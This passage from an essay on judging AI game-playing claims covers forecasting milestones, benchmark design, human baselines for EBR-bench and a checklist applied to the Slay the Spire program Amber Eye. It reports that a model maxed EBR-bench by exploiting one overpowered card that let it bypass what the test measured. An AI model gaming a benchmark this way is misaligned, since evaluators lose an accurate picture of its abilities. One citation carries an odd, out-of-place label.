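where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. He credited the researchers with a 50% forecast for StarCraft, which adds 0.25 to the total either way. Their overall score did get worse, from 0.19 to 0.21, but only because he changed his verdict on another task at the same time.

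Two similar questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had opposite outcomes. *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat* required a win over any professional player and resolved as met on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind revealed AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa. *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) opened that November, shortly after AlphaStar's games against Serral, and closed four years later without a success.

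How a survey asks for a forecast can matter as much as the task. Levermore notes that researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median answer of ten years, while others asked for the chance of it happening within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

All three dates in the 2016 StarCraft forecast have now passed, and no published program appears to have beaten the best players from video alone. The researchers may still have been right, because they were forecasting when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A public success would prove feasibility, but the lack of one may only mean that the laboratories were working on something else. DeepMind, the most likely candidate, had declared its StarCraft challenge complete in 2019. Asking when someone will demonstrate a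 result would give a clearer answer, although the date would then also depend on laboratories' priorities.

### When to use a milestone and when to use a level

A milestone is the better target when one success is enough to settle the question. If people doubt that an agent can find a diamond without ever seeing a person do it, one genuine example shows that it can, so DreamerV3's success rate of 0.4% was sufficient.

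Milestones also suit decisions that depend on one ability. A company deciding whether to release a model may need to know whether the model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, which its rank among rival models does not show. But the result can go out of date. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Ou and Burnham, 2026) points out that a model that learns on the job could gain dangerous abilities after its developer has tested it.

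A third use for milestones is in fields with no agreed scale. Calculating a total score for Minecraft requires deciding how many diamonds a good house is worth, and using a milestone avoids that decision.

The terms of a milestone need care, though. Manifold's prediction market question *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2* concerns a card game in which a player who loses must start over. The model has to win three runs in a row at the lowest difficulty, without reloading a saved game to undo a mistake. It may keep notes on its failures, but while playing it may not use a solver (a program that calculates good moves).

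Three wins in a row may sound like reliable play, but that depends on the number of attempts. An agent that wins half its games has a 12.5% chance of winning any given three, and a 79% chance of winning three in a row at some point in 20 games. The question's creator later added that the model should have a better than 75% chance of achieving a streak. If it gets only one try at three games, it has to win each with a probability of at least

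$$0.75^{1/3} \approx 0.91$$

so the two readings require very different agents.

A level is better for ranking systems, tracking a trend or comparing a system with people, because these all depend on how far apart the results are. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The best models' scores on it have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A dated list of milestones could not provide such a rate, because nobody knows the distance from one milestone to the next.

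Tracking progress over time requires a fixed scale. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each language model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the forerunner of StarCraft II. The first version of the test used Elo ratings, which are hard to compare across groups of competitors. The second uses the win rate against 13 fixed opponents, most of them competitive programs written by people. The score can't rise further once a model beats them all, but that is some way off, since the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against three of the strongest opponents.

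Testers can also turn a milestone into a level by setting it at several difficulties. Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, report that the best language models win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the game at all, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The easiest setting now does little to separate the best models, while the hardest would probably have produced only failures in the spring.

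### What a report should contain

Volz and Naujoks propose that anyone who publishes a game-playing result should describe:

- the problem, including which abilities the game requires and what makes it hard for people and for programs;
- the complexity of the program, so that readers don't compare a cheap method with a very expensive one as if they were alike;
- how the researchers collected and combined the results, with the statistics.

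To test a particular ability, such as memory, a researcher would pick several games that all require it but have no other required ability in common. Good results across the whole set would then be hard to explain without memory. The researcher would also test some people, a player that moves at random and a few standard algorithms, to show what a good score is. Changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of an object, would show whether the program had learned something superficial.

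A project like AlphaStar can meet only part of this demanding standard. Volz and Naujoks acknowledge that such programs are too expensive to test extensively and that usually only one exists, so there is nothing to compare it with. They also warn against making publication depend on a benchmark score, since researchers would then concentrate on small changes that raise the score slightly.

The proposal dates from 2020, and reports on language models should now also name the model and the harness together. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in four harnesses on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model.

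### How Epoch AI built a human baseline

A claim that a system plays "better than people" is only as reliable as the sample of people used for comparison. For example, the human reference for EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test of whether models learn from experience, changed within two months.

The models play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and has 21 objectives. A model plays ten times and can keep notes. Its score is the better of its last two playthroughs.

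When Ou and Burnham launched the test in July 2026, they measured random play and took their human reference from one experienced player, who had recently reached 20 objectives. Players in this game lose cards through "fatigue", and a day ends when they run out. An average of 3.5 cards a round were lost with random play, 2.1 by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each, and about 0.6 by the expert, which put the models about halfway from random play to expert play. But a day lasted 5.3 rounds with random play, 7.7 for the models and about 15 for the expert, so by the length of a day the models were only a quarter of the way. Both measures come from the same games, so reporting only the first would have been accurate but flattering to the models.

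One expert can show what is possible but not how well people usually do. From 15 July to 15 August, Epoch AI therefore had 15 people with differing experience play the game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the arrangements:

- The participants came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators.
- Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They earned a 25% bonus for a score of at least 10 and a 50% bonus for at least 15.
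- They used a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' version, with boxes and colours to make it easier to read, and had as nearly as possible the same information.
- They had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted. Because the game takes so long, they could stop earlier if they announced in advance which two would count.

The matching rules and interface are the strongest part of this design, and paying for good scores gave participants a reason to try. The sample is weaker. Epoch AI excluded two participants who dropped out, and if they left because they were doing badly, the average of the other 13 is too high. With so few people, the average is also imprecise. If individual scores had a standard deviation of five objectives, the standard error would be 5/√13, or about 1.4 objectives.

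Epoch AI reports that the best models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. The humans were a small group of people the creators knew, some of whom already had experience with the game. Complete beginners would have been easier for the models to beat.

Other human references are less like a typical person than they sound. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved at least part of it. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% alone. If ten people each solved a random 60% of the tasks, 99.8% of the tasks would be solved by at least two of them on average, so the group would look almost perfect. The position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 human baselines and found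 that researchers' methods were generally not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims of "super-human" performance. By comparison, EBR-bench's documentation of its methods is unusually open.

### Questions for an announced result

These cases, and the ones from StarCraft and Minecraft, suggest seven questions to ask about any announcement:

1. **Which interface did the system use?** Reading the game as data is a different task from looking at the screen.
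2. **What help did it have?** Help includes human examples, rewards for intermediate steps, route planners and a person who steps in.
3. **How many attempts did it make?** One success in one attempt is much stronger evidence than one in a thousand.
4. **What was the success rate?** The answer should cover every attempt under the same rules, including the failures.
5. **What did it cost?** A higher price does not guarantee a better result, since GPT-6 Astra's better harness on ARC-AGI-3 was also the cheaper one.
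6. **Compared with whom?** The people or programs in the comparison should have faced the same test. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet this condition.
7. **Could a script do it?** If simple hand-written rules reach the same target, reaching it is little evidence of learning or planning.

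The announcement of Amber Eye, a 2026 program that plays the original Slay the Spire, is a good example to practice on. In *Amber Eye*, the developer, 8e9f, describes the program as "approaching top-level play" and reports 90 wins in 100 games at the top difficulty with one character, the Ironclad.

Amber Eye played the real game through a modified version of CommunicationMod, an add-on that passes the game's state to a program as data. It therefore didn't have to recognise anything on the screen. It also couldn't look up which cards would come next, because it had no access to the random numbers that decide them.

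The system had no human games to copy and learned by playing, with methods based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. Its main help was a simulator the developer built, which let it practise quickly and examine about 262,000 positions before each move. A person can't examine that many, but game engines normally search this way, and the announcement states the number.

The evidence on attempts is excellent because 8e9f uploaded all 100 games. With 90 wins, the true success rate probably lies between about 83% and 94%. The announced streak of 19 wins adds almost nothing, because 90 wins and 10 losses in random order would include a streak at least that long about 87% of the time.

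Training took about a month on one desktop computer, which is very little computing by the standards of AlphaStar or VPT. The program played about 13.8 million games in that time. At an hour per game, a person would need nearly 1,600 years of nonstop play to match that. The result is impressive for how little computing it took, but it is little evidence that the program learns quickly.

A reader needs the win rates of the best human players, with the same character and at the same difficulty, to check the claim of "approaching top-level play". The language models that win up to 20% of runs at the hardest setting are a poor substitute because they weren't built specifically for this game.

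A fixed list of moves would fail because the cards and enemies change from run to run. Hand-written rules for judging a position are a more serious alternative. If the developer gave such rules the same simulator and search, any remaining gap in performance would show how much the trained network contributes. On the evidence so far, Amber Eye is a very strong and cheap specialist. The claim about top players is plausible, but the human figures are needed to support it.

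### The charge of moving the goalposts

When critics respond to a success by asking for something harder, supporters often accuse them of moving the goalposts, and sometimes the accusation is fair. Suppose someone said in 2018 that beating a StarCraft professional would prove human-like strategic thinking, then said in 2019, after a program had won, that it must also play from video. That person should first admit that the program met the old standard or explain why that standard was a mistake.

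The video condition in the AI Impacts survey dates from 2016, so pointing out that AlphaStar did not meet it does not change the target after the result. Someone who says that AlphaStar's rating doesn't show general capability is making a different objection. They accept the result but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. This objection would be just as sound if someone first thought of it after the match, because a rating in one game never supported a claim about other tasks.

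A critic who repeatedly decides that a test was bad only after a system passes it should probably trust their own sense of what is hard a little less. Developers also change targets, usually to make them easier. For example, DeepMind set out to defeat top human players and settled for Grandmaster level.

EBR-bench is a harder case. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, who co-wrote the launch report. In September 2026 Epoch AI banned the card because it let players bypass much of what the test was supposed to measure, such as managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Epoch AI acknowledged that the strategy was legitimate, that its best human player had used it too, and that the change was "unfortunately" retroactive.

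This is a new demand made after a success, though Epoch AI had a fair point about what the old score measured. But earlier models had played the card without working out how to exploit it, so the ban excludes a discovery that was arguably an example of the learning the benchmark was meant to measure. The human games also took place before the ban, so the best human score is no longer directly comparable with the scores of models that play without the card.

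Epoch AI handled the change well in other respects. It checked that several other leading models scored about the same without the card, and it plans to keep testing new models with and without it. It has also revised its conclusion as models improved. In July its headline was that AI does not get better at the game with practice, but Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.
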